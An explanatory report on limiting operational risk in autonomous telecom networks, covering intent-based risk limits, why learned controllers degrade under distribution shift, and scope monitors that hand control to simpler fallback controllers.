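# Limiting the operational risk of autonomous networks with constraints stated as intent

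## Autonomous networks, intents and operational risk

An autonomous network is a telecommunications or data-centre network whose management software decides on and carries out changes with little or no human action. The controller is the part of that software that chooses the actions. Engineers may write its rules by hand, or it may learn them from data. A controller can harm the service it manages by switching off equipment that customers need or by leaving a fault alone until it spreads. An operator can limit this risk by stating, in a form the software can process, how much risk the controller may accept. This bound is called a risk limit, and the formal statement that contains it is called an intent.

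### What a controller controls

In a mobile network, phones connect by radio to base stations. Each base station serves one or more cells, areas in which a phone can connect on a particular frequency band. Cells overlap so that a moving phone can pass from one to the next. A transport network of fibre, microwave links and routers carries the traffic to the core, which verifies the subscriber's identity, tracks the phone and links it to the internet and other networks. An operator can run several slices on this shared equipment, each a virtual network with its own guarantees. For example, a hospital's slice can keep delays short while the public slice is congested.

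Each of these domains produces measurements and accepts commands, and *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) models them this way. The measurements operators watch most closely are key performance indicators, such as the share of dropped calls. A service-level objective sets a measurable target for one aspect of performance, such as a delay below 20 milliseconds over a given period. A service-level agreement (SLA) is a contract that promises a customer such targets, often with penalties if they are missed.

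A controller works in a closed loop. It measures the network, decides, acts and measures again. Engineers usually divide the loop into four steps (monitor, analyse, plan, execute). For example, a controller might switch cells off at night to save energy. Shortly after one in the morning, it reads how many phones each cell is serving and how much radio capacity they use. It compares the figures with past nights, forecasts the load until dawn and finds three cells almost idle. It then works out which of the three could be replaced by neighbouring cells without overloading them. Finally, it hands the last phones over to those neighbours and turns the transmitters off. If the next measurements show that speeds have dropped, the controller turns a cell back on.

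A timer that switched the same cells off at one and on again at five would also be automation. Zhang and colleagues classify this kind of automation as open-loop because no measurement corrects it. The timer would switch the cells off even on the night of a concert.

### Levels of autonomy, and where operators stand

The industry grades its progress on a six-level scale from TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and their suppliers. The descriptions in the table below condense TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024). The division of work between people and software up to Level 4 comes from 3GPP, which writes mobile network standards, as reproduced in iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*.

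| Level | What the software does | Who decides on an action | Who handles the intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Helps with monitoring | People | People |
| 1, assisted | Runs single repetitive tasks that people configured beforehand | People | People |
| 2, partial | Runs closed loops for particular equipment under fixed rules | People | People |
| 3, conditional | Senses changes and adjusts itself within some domains | People and software | People |
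| 4, high | Predicts problems and manages services across domains | Software | People and software |
| 5, full | Runs closed loops across many services and domains, over their whole life cycle | Software | Software |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 is the one that matters for risk, because the software takes over the decision. According to Telecoms Tech News' *level 4 autonomous networks explained*, a person still sets the objective at Level 4, and the system sets its own only at Level 5.

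TM Forum's survey of March 2026, which Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026) summarises, placed most operators between Levels 2 and 3. About 21% of respondents put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. A study by the consultancy Accenture, however, put 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1 and found that only 22% expected to reach Level 4 by 2030. The two results are hard to reconcile, and TM Forum itself found its assessment tool too subjective, so any industry average deserves caution.

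Certifications are firmer evidence, but they cover less. TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026) reports that by November 2026 TM Forum had issued 53 Level 4 certifications to 20 operators, up from 15 at six operators, with 87% of them in Asia. Each certification applies to one scenario, meaning one operational task in one part of the network. Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* (2026) reports that the Malaysian operator DNB, for example, earned Level 4 for three of the five categories of radio fault that TM Forum assesses. DNB says those three account for 98% of its day-to-day incidents.

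Operators are aiming for more autonomy than their networks have now. Telefónica ended 2025 with 12 Level 4 use cases in operation and wants an average level of 3.75 by 2028 and 4 by 2030, according to Computer Weekly's *Telefónica accelerates its transformation to autonomous networks* (2026). The Emirati operator e& also aims for Level 4 by 2030 and Level 5 after that, though its plan keeps human governance and policy controls central, according to Zawya's *E& UAE unveils strategic blueprint for autonomous networks in AI era* (2026).

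### Intents, rules and commands

As the level of autonomy rises, people specify fewer of the software's actions and more of the results it should achieve. *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022) defines intent as a set of goals that a network should meet and outcomes that it should deliver, declared without specifying how to reach them. The document, also known as RFC 9315, records the consensus of an internet research group and is not a standard. TM Forum's *Intent-based Automation* defines intent as a formal statement of everything that a technical system is expected to do, including the goals, requirements and constraints it has to respect. The two definitions are similar, but TM Forum's is more useful for risk because it explicitly includes constraints, and a risk limit is a constraint.

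Clemm and colleagues also list statements that are not intent. An order to give an interface a certain address is device configuration. An instruction to raise an alert whenever the load on an interface passes a threshold is a rule. Rules have the form "if A, do B". For the night-time energy controller, with invented figures, the difference looks like this:

- Command: switch off cell 3 at 01:00.
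- Rule: if fewer than five phones have used a cell for 30 minutes, switch it off.
- Intent: between midnight and 05:00, use as little energy as possible in this district while at least 95% of users get 10 megabits per second or more.

A command specifies an action, and a rule also specifies when to take it, so a colleague can read the rule and foresee what the network will do. An intent leaves both the action and the circumstances to an intent management function, the software that receives intents, decides how to fulfil them and reports on the result. That software might switch off cells, lower their power or move traffic to another band, perhaps in a combination that the operations team has never tried. Clemm and colleagues call this a transfer of reasoning from the human to the system. They combine it with supervision, so the system takes its own decisions but must report and escalate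 what its users need to know. An intent also stays in force after the network first meets it, so the software has to keep checking that the network still meets it.

One of their examples already contains a kind of limit. The network must maximise utilisation, even if delay and loss increase, unless service levels have fallen 20% or more below their historical mean. This limit applies only after service has deteriorated. A risk-management intent is meant to also limit the chance that the software's actions will cause such a deterioration.

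### Operational risk

Operational risk combines the chance that a controller's action, or its failure to act, harms the service with the size of that harm. The definition includes failure to act because doing nothing can be the worse choice. T-Mobile's network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, according to its technology chief's remarks at an industry congress, reported by Fierce Network. He told Reuters (*AT&T, T-Mobile tighten AI guardrails as autonomous networks remain years away*) that the self-organising network restored coverage to about 66% of customers within an hour and 90% within eight hours, in most cases before the electricity came back. A controller that did nothing whenever it was unsure would probably have left many of them without service for longer.

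The definition follows common practice in risk analysis. *Managing AI use in telecom infrastructures* (van der Vorst, Jelicic and colleagues, 2020), a study by the research firm Dialogic for the Dutch telecom regulator, describes a risk as an event, its probability and its negative effect. The greater the product of probability and effect, the greater the risk. By that measure, a 1-in-1,000 chance of cutting off 50,000 users equals a 1-in-10 chance of cutting off 500, since both average 50 users. An operator that carries emergency calls is unlikely to regard the two as equal. The study adds a more basic warning, that a model can only cover risks that somebody is able to know about.

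Their study asks which properties of an AI application raise the risk, and three of its answers concern the controller itself.

Autonomy applies to both learning and acting. Engineers can test a model trained once on fixed data before deploying it on the network, but a model that updates itself continuously changes too often to be tested this way. Autonomy in acting ranges from software that only advises, to software that a person can stop or that hard rules constrain, to software that acts directly and that people can control only by switching it off.

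**Unpredictability** grows with the complexity of the model. Engineers cannot easily tell from a deep neural network's many coefficients why it produces a given output, and a small change in the input can flip that output. With a thousand or more input variables, nobody can test every combination.

The **range of actions** an algorithm is allowed to take affects how much damage it can do. One that tunes a single radio parameter can do less harm than one that reroutes traffic or reconfigures the network.

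The paper names a fourth factor, the sphere of influence, which depends on where the application is located. An error in a single mast affects the connections there, but an error in a central system that controls other systems may affect every user.

They scored typical applications from 1 to 10 on such properties. AI-based power management, which includes the night-time controller, appeared fairly harmless, with 2 to 5 for breadth of action and 5 for reach, while self-organising networks scored 10 on both. Yet the same study uses power management in its hypothetical example of a chain reaction. The controller detects no users near a base station for a long time and switches the station off. A second system, which works out which stations a phone can move between, then fails. Other stations now appear to have less traffic, so the controller switches those off too, and the outage spreads through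 the network. Each shutdown would look reasonable on the data available at that moment. The low scores did not reflect this danger because they rated the application in isolation, a limitation the authors acknowledge. Because systems can interact in this way, and controllers can conflict outright, limiting any single controller is not enough.

### When nobody approves each change

In a conventionally run network, an engineer who approves a change also judges its risk. She may know, for example, that there is a match at the stadium tonight, that the supplier's last update went badly, or that the ring being changed serves a hospital. In *Autonomous network operations*, an article from the equipment maker Ericsson, Johnston, Niemöller and colleagues (2026) describe how engineers apply this judgement through cautious maintenance windows and rollback plans. Much of it is never written down. In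 their account, an autonomous network replaces it with guardrails, trials of a change on a small part of the network first, and automatic criteria for undoing the change, all built into the software. Someone still has to choose the threshold at which a change is undone.

A service target specifies the required result but not the acceptable probability of missing it. Suppose the energy controller has two plans for the night. The first switches off three cells and would miss the 95% target on one night in 1,000. The second switches off five and would miss it on one night in 20. On an ordinary night both meet the target and the second saves more energy, so a controller that follows the intent literally picks the second. The engineer might well have refused it. If the operator has not said which odds are acceptable, they are set by a safety margin that a developer at the supplier chose or by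 the weights of a trained model. Clemm and colleagues remark that networks are "not clairvoyant" about their operators' goals, and the same holds for their operators' tolerance of risk.

Another option is to keep an engineer in the loop. Johnston and colleagues want people to approve or override actions in sensitive domains, and to be able to pause the automation at any stage. However, requiring approval for every change gives up the speed that the operator wanted, and it may protect less than it appears to. Van der Vorst and colleagues point out that people who watch a system that is usually right come to trust it and stop paying attention, so the system effectively runs without human oversight. They also doubt that a person can always understand the consequences of a decision and step in quickly enough. A stated limit also helps here, because it can separate the few actions that need an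 engineer's attention from the many that do not.

### Operators' doubts in late 2026

Operators also expressed reservations as the certificates accumulated. AT&T's technology chief, Jeremy Legg, told Reuters in October 2026 that handing entire networks to AI-driven systems was still "years away", because complex problems still need human intervention. AT&T already lets software analyse fault reports and sometimes make the repair. T-Mobile's John Saw said that his company was spending more on monitoring and response. Both men were talking largely about security, including third-party AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself), so their remarks are only partial evidence about the risk that a controller misjudges an action.

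Rakuten Symphony, the sister software company of the Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile, says its network operations centre has reached Level 4 autonomy. But its vice-president for data and AI products spoke of "apprehension" in TelecomTV's *Rakuten Symphony on the real journey to Level 4 autonomy* (2026). He cited the number of tokens (the units of text that language models process) the system consumes and the available models, which he said are "only up to 80%". Terje Jensen, the security officer at Telenor, warned that the most capable new AI models could create crisis scenarios that existing recovery plans do not cover, according to TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing*. Telenor is reviewing those plans but has not halted its AI work.

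The sharpest criticism came from TM Forum's own head of trustworthy AI, Guy Lupo, who told TelecomTV, "You can be at Level 4 autonomy, but not trusted." He wants operators to be able to show which agent took an action, what it changed and whether it stayed within its permissions. In a survey by TM Forum and IBM, 72% of operators believed that their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that the degree of automation is an unreliable guide to whether a system should have authority to change the network. At a TM Forum hackathon in Dallas in October 2026, the winning team built a control that stopped autonomous operations when they breached predefined limits and passed the decision to a person.

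## Why learned controllers degrade outside their intended scope

When no engineer approves each change, the operator depends on the tests that engineers ran before the controller went live. Those tests cover the controller's intended scope, the range of network states, traffic and actions for which its developers designed, trained and tested it. Outside that range, a learned controller can perform far worse than it did in those tests. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

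### What training error measures

To train a model, developers adjust its parameters until its average loss over many examples is small. The loss measures how wrong one output is, for example as the gap between forecast and actual load. Let P be the distribution of the training examples, meaning how often each combination of inputs x and outcome y occurs, and let Q be the corresponding distribution on the live network. Training minimises the average loss under P, but the model's performance in operation depends on the average loss under Q. Developers normally test the model on data held back from training, which shows whether it has only memorised its examples. However, the held-back data usually come from P as well, so the test does not measure the loss under Q.

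The night-time energy controller relies on a load forecast. Suppose the forecast is off by 2% of a cell's capacity on ordinary nights and by 40% on nights with a big event nearby, and that one training night in 100 had an event. The average training error is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 40 = 2.38%. When the festival season starts, one night in ten has an event. The average error more than doubles, to 0.90 × 2 + 0.10 × 40 = 5.8%, although the forecast is as accurate on each kind of night as before.

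Training leaves the weakness in place because a small improvement on ordinary nights lowers the average training error almost as much as a large improvement on event nights. With the same numbers, halving the error on event nights from 40% to 20% would lower the average by 0.2 percentage points, and cutting the error on ordinary nights from 2% to 1.8% would lower it by almost as much. The model also has 99 times as many ordinary nights to learn from.

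If no state becomes more than k times as common as it was in training, and the same inputs still lead to the same outcomes, the average error in use is at most k times the training average. In this example k is 10, so the average error in use is at most 23.8%. If a state never occurred in training, no such k exists. Two models can agree on every training example, and so have the same training error, yet give opposite answers in that state.

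Ericsson's *Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems* (2026) says that training data should have the same statistical properties as the real world. This is good advice for average conditions, but a representative sample of nights still contains very few events. Ericsson also recommends tests that change an input and check that the output changes in the expected direction. For example, adding phones to a cell should raise the load forecast. These tests can cover states that nobody has recorded, but only if a tester thinks of them.

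### Four ways out of the scope

During a stadium event, thousands of phones gather in cells that normally serve a few hundred, but a given load still causes the same congestion as before. The input distributions P(x) and Q(x) differ, while the distribution of outcomes for given inputs, P(y|x), stays the same. Data from other busy nights can correct the model because the relation between load and congestion in that data still holds.

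A software upgrade can change P(y|x), the relation between a controller's inputs and the outcome it predicts. Suppose a new release allocates radio capacity differently, so that a load of 70% now causes the delays that used to appear at 85%. The forecast is then wrong even though every input looks familiar, and training on data from before the upgrade makes it worse by reinforcing the old relation.

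The controller's own actions can also take the network into states missing from its training data. Suppose the training logs come from engineers who never switched off more than three cells in a district. If the controller switches off a fourth, the remaining cells carry loads that appear in no log. Its next decision rests on a forecast for this unfamiliar state, and a mistake can push the network further from the states in the logs. The hypothetical outage in the Dialogic study followed this pattern, with each shutdown making the next one look reasonable. The risk accumulates over repeated decisions. If each decision has a 1% chance of leading out of the familiar states, a controller that decides every 15 minutes from midnight to five makes 20 decisions and leaves those states on about 18% of nights. A test that scores each decision separately against the logs would miss this accumulated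 risk.

Choosing the action with the highest estimated value introduces error even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose plan A saves 100 kilowatt-hours a night and the controller estimates this accurately. Plan B saves only 80, but the logs contain so few examples of it that the controller's estimate after training is equally likely to be 40 or 120. If the estimate is 40, the controller picks A and saves 100. If it is 120, the controller picks B, predicts savings of 120 and saves 80. On average, it predicts savings of 110 but saves 90, which is less than it would save by always using A.

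Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, and it grows with the number of options. If ten plans are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 kilowatt-hours, the highest estimate will be about 15 kilowatt-hours too high on average. Estimates are least accurate for actions with little data, so a search for the best action tends to lead towards the edge of the scope. A controller that looks for the most profitable action under a risk limit will likewise tend to find actions whose risk it has underestimated.

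### A controller trained in emulation meets real traffic

A large randomised trial in 2019 tested learned controllers on video streaming. A streaming service stores each short chunk of video in several versions, and an algorithm picks which version to send next. A larger version looks better, but if it arrives late the picture freezes. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) compared five such algorithms on Puffer, a free website the researchers built to stream live television. Puffer randomly assigned each session to an algorithm, without telling the viewer which. The main comparison covered 637,189 streams and 13.1 years of viewing.

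The simplest algorithm, BBA, chose chunks according to how many seconds of video the viewer's device had buffered. Pensieve, a neural network, had learned to choose them by trial and error in simulation (reinforcement learning). Its designers had reported that it beat BBA and two classical planning algorithms, both in emulation and on real networks. On Puffer, Pensieve's video froze for 0.17% of viewing time and BBA's for 0.19%, a difference within the margin of error. Pensieve's picture quality was lower, at 16.26 decibels against BBA's 16.56 on a scale that compares each frame with the original. Part of the quality gap may be because Pensieve maximised the amount of data per second and had no access to the quality score.

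The team's own algorithm, Fugu, allows a cleaner comparison. It uses a neural network to predict how long a chunk will take to arrive, and a classical planner uses the predictions to choose. When trained on data from Puffer itself, Fugu had the best picture quality of the five, 16.64 decibels, and video froze for 0.13% of the time. Yan and colleagues also trained a version in an emulator that replayed recorded broadband speeds. They described its performance with real viewers as "horrible" compared with every other algorithm in the test. The two versions differed in where their training data came from, so training in the emulator probably caused the poor performance.

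A replayed recording fixes the available speed at each moment regardless of what the algorithm sends, but on the real internet the measured speed depends partly on the size of the chunk the algorithm chooses. The recorded speeds also had a markedly different distribution from those on Puffer. To test whether this difference explained Pensieve's results, the team retrained Pensieve on speeds recorded on Puffer and ran another trial with 3.8 years of viewing. Pensieve improved but remained significantly worse than both BBA and Fugu. Training on speeds from Puffer was evidently not enough, which fits the view that the simulator's failure to model the effect of the algorithm's choices also mattered.

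Puffer's data also illustrate the festival example with real measurements. Connections slower than 6 megabits per second made up 14% of viewing time but 83% of stalls. If their share of viewing time doubled to 28% and nothing else changed, total stalls would rise by about 80%.

In a side experiment, the team tested a version of Fugu that used only its best guess of how long each chunk of video would take to arrive. This can make the planner overestimate an action. Fugu's planner subtracts 100 points for each second of expected freezing from a quality score that is usually around 16. Suppose three seconds of video are buffered, and a large chunk has a 90% chance of arriving in two seconds and a 10% chance of arriving in eight. Using only the best guess, two seconds, the planner expects no freeze. Using the full probabilities, it expects a freeze of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 seconds and subtracts 50 points.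 The best guess therefore overestimates the large chunk's score by 50 points. When the team ran the best-guess version on the site, the picture froze five times as much, with no significant gain in quality.

### Four years of drift in a mobile network

Streaming algorithms act every few seconds, but mobile operators also use learned forecasts for slower decisions, such as where to add capacity. *LEAF* (Liu, Bronzino and colleagues, 2021) studied such forecasts using daily measurements from January 2018 to March 2022, collected from up to 898 of a major carrier's base stations in and around one large American city. The team trained several kinds of model to forecast six performance indicators 180 days ahead, then left the models unchanged and tracked their errors.

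Every kind of model became less accurate at predicting the volume of downloaded data at the same times. Errors jumped in April 2020, when people in lockdown moved less and used home broadband, and the models overestimated mobile traffic. The errors later subsided, rose again from March 2021 and peaked around January 2022. Models trained on one week of data drifted in the same pattern as those trained on a full year.

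Two of the mechanisms seem to have caused the errors of early 2022. Errors were high at the highest traffic volumes, which the training data did not cover. But in part of the middle range, where the model had fitted its training data very well, errors were more than ten times the training level. A changed relation between inputs and outcomes would explain that, although some other input may have moved out of range unnoticed. The worst errors came mostly from suburban base stations, where people changed their movements after the winter break. The citywide average alone would not have shown where the model was failing.

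Forecasting the next hour is easier than forecasting the next half-year, so these errors do not show how large a night-time energy controller's errors would be. Lockdowns, upgrades and changing habits affect both kinds of forecast.

### Radio networks and language models in 2025 and 2026

Newer forecasters still have this problem. *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* (2026) tested two neural forecasters of mobile traffic in five drift scenarios. In nearly all of them, both forecasters made their largest errors when drift was left uncorrected. The paper also tested a small add-on, based on a method from industrial control, that adjusts each forecast according to recent errors. The add-on reduced errors in nearly all cells, and for most cells it helped most in a scenario with a local hotspot, the closest of the five to a stadium event. Because it relies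 on past errors, it cannot prevent the first bad forecast.

A further difficulty for controllers that act on a radio network is that their training environment has to respond to their actions. The 2025 paper *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks* argues that the use of reinforcement learning in live radio networks remains limited because models trained under specific conditions transfer poorly to other sites, users and radio channels. It adds that a controller sees only part of the network's state, so two situations that call for different actions can look identical to it.

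Transfer from simulator to live network sometimes succeeds. Ericsson describes an energy-saving agent, trained by reinforcement learning, that moved from a simulator to a customer's network. Before the move, engineers checked which measurements most influenced its decisions. Afterwards they summarised its behaviour in rules, such as that it activates an antenna when throughput on a certain layer is low, and compared these with what they expected. These checks are good evidence of how the agent behaves in states it had visited, but weaker evidence of how it would behave on the night of a concert if no concert had yet taken place.

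The evidence for language-model agents in network operations is weaker for agents with more authority. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed 185 sources, with searches up to August 2026. They found comparatively strong evidence for agents that only read data or help with diagnosis, and much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or run closed loops. They did not treat a proven tool for checking network configurations, for example, as evidence that an agent had used such a tool successfully.

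Realistic test data are also hard to find. Hossain and Aljoby (2026), in *AI-driven Intent-Based Networking Approach for Self-configuration of Next Generation Networks*, want to predict failures in networks that serve several intents at once. Labelled incidents are scarce, and real measurements are often noisy, late or missing. Hossain and Aljoby report promising results in controlled scenarios but list the gap between synthetic and real measurements as an open question. Until someone measures that gap, a high score on synthetic incidents is weak evidence that a model can predict failures in a live network.

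Language models also make the intended scope harder to define. Their training data are often unknown, as Ericsson points out, so an operator cannot compare P with Q even in principle. Their output can change with the wording of a request, and developers cannot test every sequence of steps an agent might take. Errors can pass from one agent to another or stay in the system's memory and affect later work. For example, an agent that records a wrong diagnosis may later start from it, which is another way a controller's own actions can take it outside the conditions it was trained for.

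### Retraining, wider simulation and larger models

Retraining on fresh data is the most common remedy, and it often helps. Liu and colleagues retrained one type of model at regular intervals, each time on the latest 14 days of data. The table shows how average forecasting error changed compared with not retraining.

| Indicator | Every 7 days | Every 30 days | Every 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download volume | −40% | −31% | −12% |
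| Peak number of active phones | −55% | −44% | −0.3% |
| Download speed | −27% | −21% | −15% |
| Successful connection set-ups | −48% | −40% | −19% |
| Dropped calls | +48% | −1% | −4% |
| Gaps in voice calls | −0.4% | +3% | +76% |

Weekly retraining cut four of the errors by a quarter or more but made forecasts of dropped calls much worse. Dropped calls come in bursts, and the last two weeks may resemble the coming period less than older data do. A longer training window might have improved those forecasts. The effect of retraining also depended on the type of model. In a related test, monthly retraining cut the error for the peak number of phones by 45% in the model used for the table but raised it by 37% in a recurrent neural network.

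The team's own method, LEAF, retrains the model when its errors shift and gives more weight to the kinds of example the model gets wrong. It reduced all six errors for the model in the table, by 4% to 47%, but still made two of the six slightly worse for the recurrent network.

No single retraining schedule suits every network. On Puffer, Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu every day and compared it with versions up to 11 months old. They could not find any benefit and called the daily retraining "overkill". Perhaps Puffer's viewers changed little, or perhaps Fugu already had enough data.

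Retraining is also inherently late. The forecaster in *Multi-grained spatial-temporal feature complementarity for accurate online cellular traffic prediction* (2025) makes small updates continuously and switches to aggressive ones when a statistical test shows that its loss has shifted. By then it has already made the errors that the test detects. A controller that overestimates an action can correct the estimate only after trying the action on customers, and one that underestimates an action may never correct the estimate because it never picks that action.

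To prevent those first errors, developers vary the sites, traffic and radio conditions in the simulator so that the controller encounters unusual states before it goes live. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks* recommends this, along with better descriptions of the network's state and data collection from both real and simulated equipment. Variety should help the controller handle changed inputs, and a simulator that responds to the controller's actions can also expose it to the consequences of its mistakes without affecting customers.

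However, varying a simulator's settings cannot add an effect that its designers left out. In Puffer's case, no selection of recorded speeds would have taught an algorithm that speed depends on chunk size. The controller also still minimises an average, now over the simulated scenarios. If stadium events make up 1% of those scenarios, the arithmetic of the festival example applies again. Developers can simulate more stadium events, but then they have to decide how much performance on ordinary nights to give up, which is partly a decision about risk.

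The case for larger models is strongest for language models. They are trained on far more than one operator's logs, including material on events, faults and upgrades missing from a small forecaster's training data. An agent can also look up recent changes before it acts, which helps when an upgrade has altered the network since training. But the records it finds may be out of date, which Bilal and colleagues list among the new risks of such agents. Adding more records may not solve this because, according to Ericsson, performance declines as the input gets longer, even in models built to accept long inputs. Broad training also cannot cover the behaviour of a software release that nobody has run yet.

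Replacing Fugu's neural network with a linear model made video on Puffer freeze 2.5 times as much, but several larger and smaller networks reached similar training losses. The gain that held up on real traffic came from training on Puffer's own data and from limiting what the network had to learn. The network only predicts arrival times, which can be checked within seconds, and the classical planner makes the decision. Even so, Yan and colleagues did not rule out that a viewer on an unfamiliar network might one day send Fugu "into a tailspin before it can be retrained".

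## Detecting that a model has left its scope

Even with retraining and wider simulation, a controller will sometimes rely on a model that no longer fits the network. A scope monitor is software that runs alongside the controller and estimates, at each decision, whether the model is still within its intended scope. If the model has probably left that scope, the monitor passes control to a simpler, better-understood fallback controller. For the night-time energy controller, the fallback could be a rule that keeps every cell switched on.

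### From measurement to handover

The monitor reads the same inputs as the load forecast, such as the number of phones in each cell and the share of radio capacity in use. It uses them to compute a score that rises as conditions move away from those in the training data. A simple score for a single input is its distance from the training average, in standard deviations. If load at one in the morning averaged 12% on the training nights, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, a load of 27% scores 5.

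Engineers choose a threshold, perhaps 4, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds it. After one alarm, or several in a row, the fallback controller takes over and switches the sleeping cells back on. The monitor also needs a rule for returning control, for example after an hour of low scores.

A low threshold gives up energy savings on many ordinary nights, but a high one leaves the model in control on nights unlike any in its training data. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) argue in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the threshold should reflect the operator's preferred balance between performance and risk.

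### Three signals of an unfamiliar state

Rotman and colleagues tested three ways to compute the score.

Detecting **novel inputs** requires no information about the controller's decisions. A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the region that contains most of the training examples, then labels each new input as inside or outside. Handing over control whenever an input falls outside can be needless, because a model may perform well on inputs unlike its training examples.

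**Disagreement among policies** uses several copies of the controller. A policy maps what a controller has observed to a probability for each action. The team trained five policies in the same environment, with different random starting weights. The copies should give similar answers where training data are plentiful, and their answers depend more on the starting weights where data are missing. The score is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of each copy's probabilities from the average of all the copies. This divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. For example, the score is zero if all five copies give "switch off cell 3" a probability of 90%, and high if two give it 90% and three give it 10%.

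**Disagreement among value estimates** uses one policy and five networks, each trained to predict how much reward the policy will collect from the current state onwards. The score is the sum of the distances between the estimates and their average. With three estimates, for example, 99, 100 and 101 would score 2, and 60, 100 and 140 would score 80.

### The comparison on video streaming

The experiment used Pensieve, which had performed disappointingly on Puffer, as the learned controller. The fallback was the simple buffer-based rule that had given better picture quality there. The team trained Pensieve separately on six sets of network speeds: 3G recordings from Norway, 4G recordings from Belgium and four artificial sets. Testing each version on all six sets gave six matched and 30 mismatched pairs of training and test conditions. To compare the signals fairly, the team set the thresholds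 so that all three monitored versions performed equally well on the matched pairs.

On those pairs, Pensieve without monitoring scored highest, followed by the monitored versions and then the buffer-based rule. The monitored versions lost some performance because they sometimes switched to the buffer-based rule when Pensieve would have done better.

On mismatched pairs, Pensieve usually did worse than the buffer-based rule and sometimes worse than choosing video versions at random. All three monitors improved its minimum, mean and median scores.

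| Signal | Training time | Time per decision | Result on the 30 mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the input | Under 8 seconds | 0.5 ms | Highest minimum and mean |
| Disagreement among policies | About 8 hours per policy | 3 ms | Lowest minimum, and a mean below random choice |
| Disagreement among value estimates | About 4 hours per network | 4 ms | Highest maximum |

The signal that required the least computation was therefore also the safest. Rotman and colleagues suspect that policy disagreement did badly because two copies can learn different policies that are equally good. One copy of the energy controller might switch off cell 2 and another cell 3, when either choice would work. The copies then disagree even in familiar conditions, so a threshold high enough to allow for this disagreement misses many unfamiliar states.

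The paper describes these results as preliminary. They come from an emulated network, one video and one learned controller, so the ranking may not hold for an energy controller. The more general finding, that a monitor with a simple fallback limits the damage from mismatched training, has better support because it held for all three signals.

### Failures that the signals miss

All three scores depend only on what the controller observes before it acts, so they miss a software upgrade that changes how much delay a given load causes, unless delay is one of the inputs.

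Models can also agree and be wrong. Five forecasting models trained only on nights without a concert may all predict a quiet night when there is a concert, because their training data has the same gap. Agreement is therefore only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, even though disagreement is good evidence of a problem.

Comparing forecasts with actual results can catch both failures, but only after the controller has acted. Input-based monitors can also be late, because they usually wait for confirmation before handing over control. Rotman and colleagues' novelty monitor waited for three unfamiliar readings in a row, which covers about 12 seconds of video. Under the same rule, an energy controller that decides every 15 minutes would take half an hour to get from the first unfamiliar reading to the third, and the crowd may have left the stadium by then.

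Slow drift is harder to detect because no single reading looks unusual. Muonagor, Bensalem and Jukan (2024), in *Predictive Intent Maintenance with Intent Drift Detection in Next Generation Networks*, illustrate it with an intent that cuts delay to a quarter of its former value. After about 75 minutes the delay gradually starts to rise, and 90 minutes later it is back at its original level. They warn that fixed thresholds may not reflect how a changing network behaves. They compared seven methods that learn normal behaviour from unlabelled data, and the clustering method DBSCAN was the most accurate, but the test network had only three hosts.

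A monitor that learns what is normal from recent data can miss gradual change. If load grows by 1% a week and the monitor compares each week with the one before, it may never raise an alarm, although load will be 68% higher after a year. The monitor also has to compare current data with the model's original training data.

*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) presents REGUARD, a tool that searches in advance for realistic network conditions in which a controller does much worse than the best of a set of established algorithms. The comparison excludes outages in which every algorithm fails. On a fast link with occasional packet loss, for example, Sage, a learned controller that sets how fast computers send data, achieved 94% less throughput than the established algorithm BBR. REGUARD found conditions in which Pensieve,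 Sage and a learned load balancer lost 43–64% of the achievable performance.

It then compares the controller's steps with those of the more successful algorithm and turns the differences into simple rules. When a rule detects a risky state, it makes a limited correction. Otherwise, the controller acts as before. The first round of rules closed 79–85% of the gap. The protected controllers also did better in difficult scenarios from other testing tools, so the rules' benefits were not specific to the cases that the search found.

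Such rules can catch mistakes that a novelty monitor would miss because the state looks familiar. However, the largest loss a search finds is only a lower bound on the worst possible loss, so finding only small losses does not prove that the controller is safe. Novelty monitoring is still useful for conditions that nobody thought to include in the search.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods replace a guessed threshold with one that limits the rate of false alarms. Engineers set aside n examples that the model did not train on and compute the monitor's score for each. When a new state arrives with score s, the monitor computes

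p = (1 + number of set-aside scores that are at least s) / (n + 1)

and raises an alarm if p is no greater than a chosen rate α. With 999 set-aside scores and α = 1%, it raises an alarm when at most nine of them are as high as the new one.

A state from the same conditions as the set-aside examples causes an alarm with probability at most α. This guarantee holds for any model and any score, even with few examples, provided that the new example and the set-aside ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has at most a 1% chance of landing in the top 1%.

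Network data often violate this assumption. Load in one minute resembles load in the minute before, and scores set aside in March may not represent those in December. The guarantee also does not cover missed alarms, so even a useless monitor that gave every state a random score would satisfy it.

Engineers can use the same method to put a range around a forecast. Suppose they set aside 99 nights, and the forecast is off by 2 percentage points on 98 of them and by 40 points on the one night with a festival. For a 95% range, the method takes the 95th smallest error, which is 2 points. A range of plus or minus 2 points contains the true load on about 99% of nights, but on none of the festival nights, when the operator most needs the range. If one night in ten has a festival, coverage falls to 90%, because the 95% guarantee is an average that assumes conditions like those of the 99 nights.

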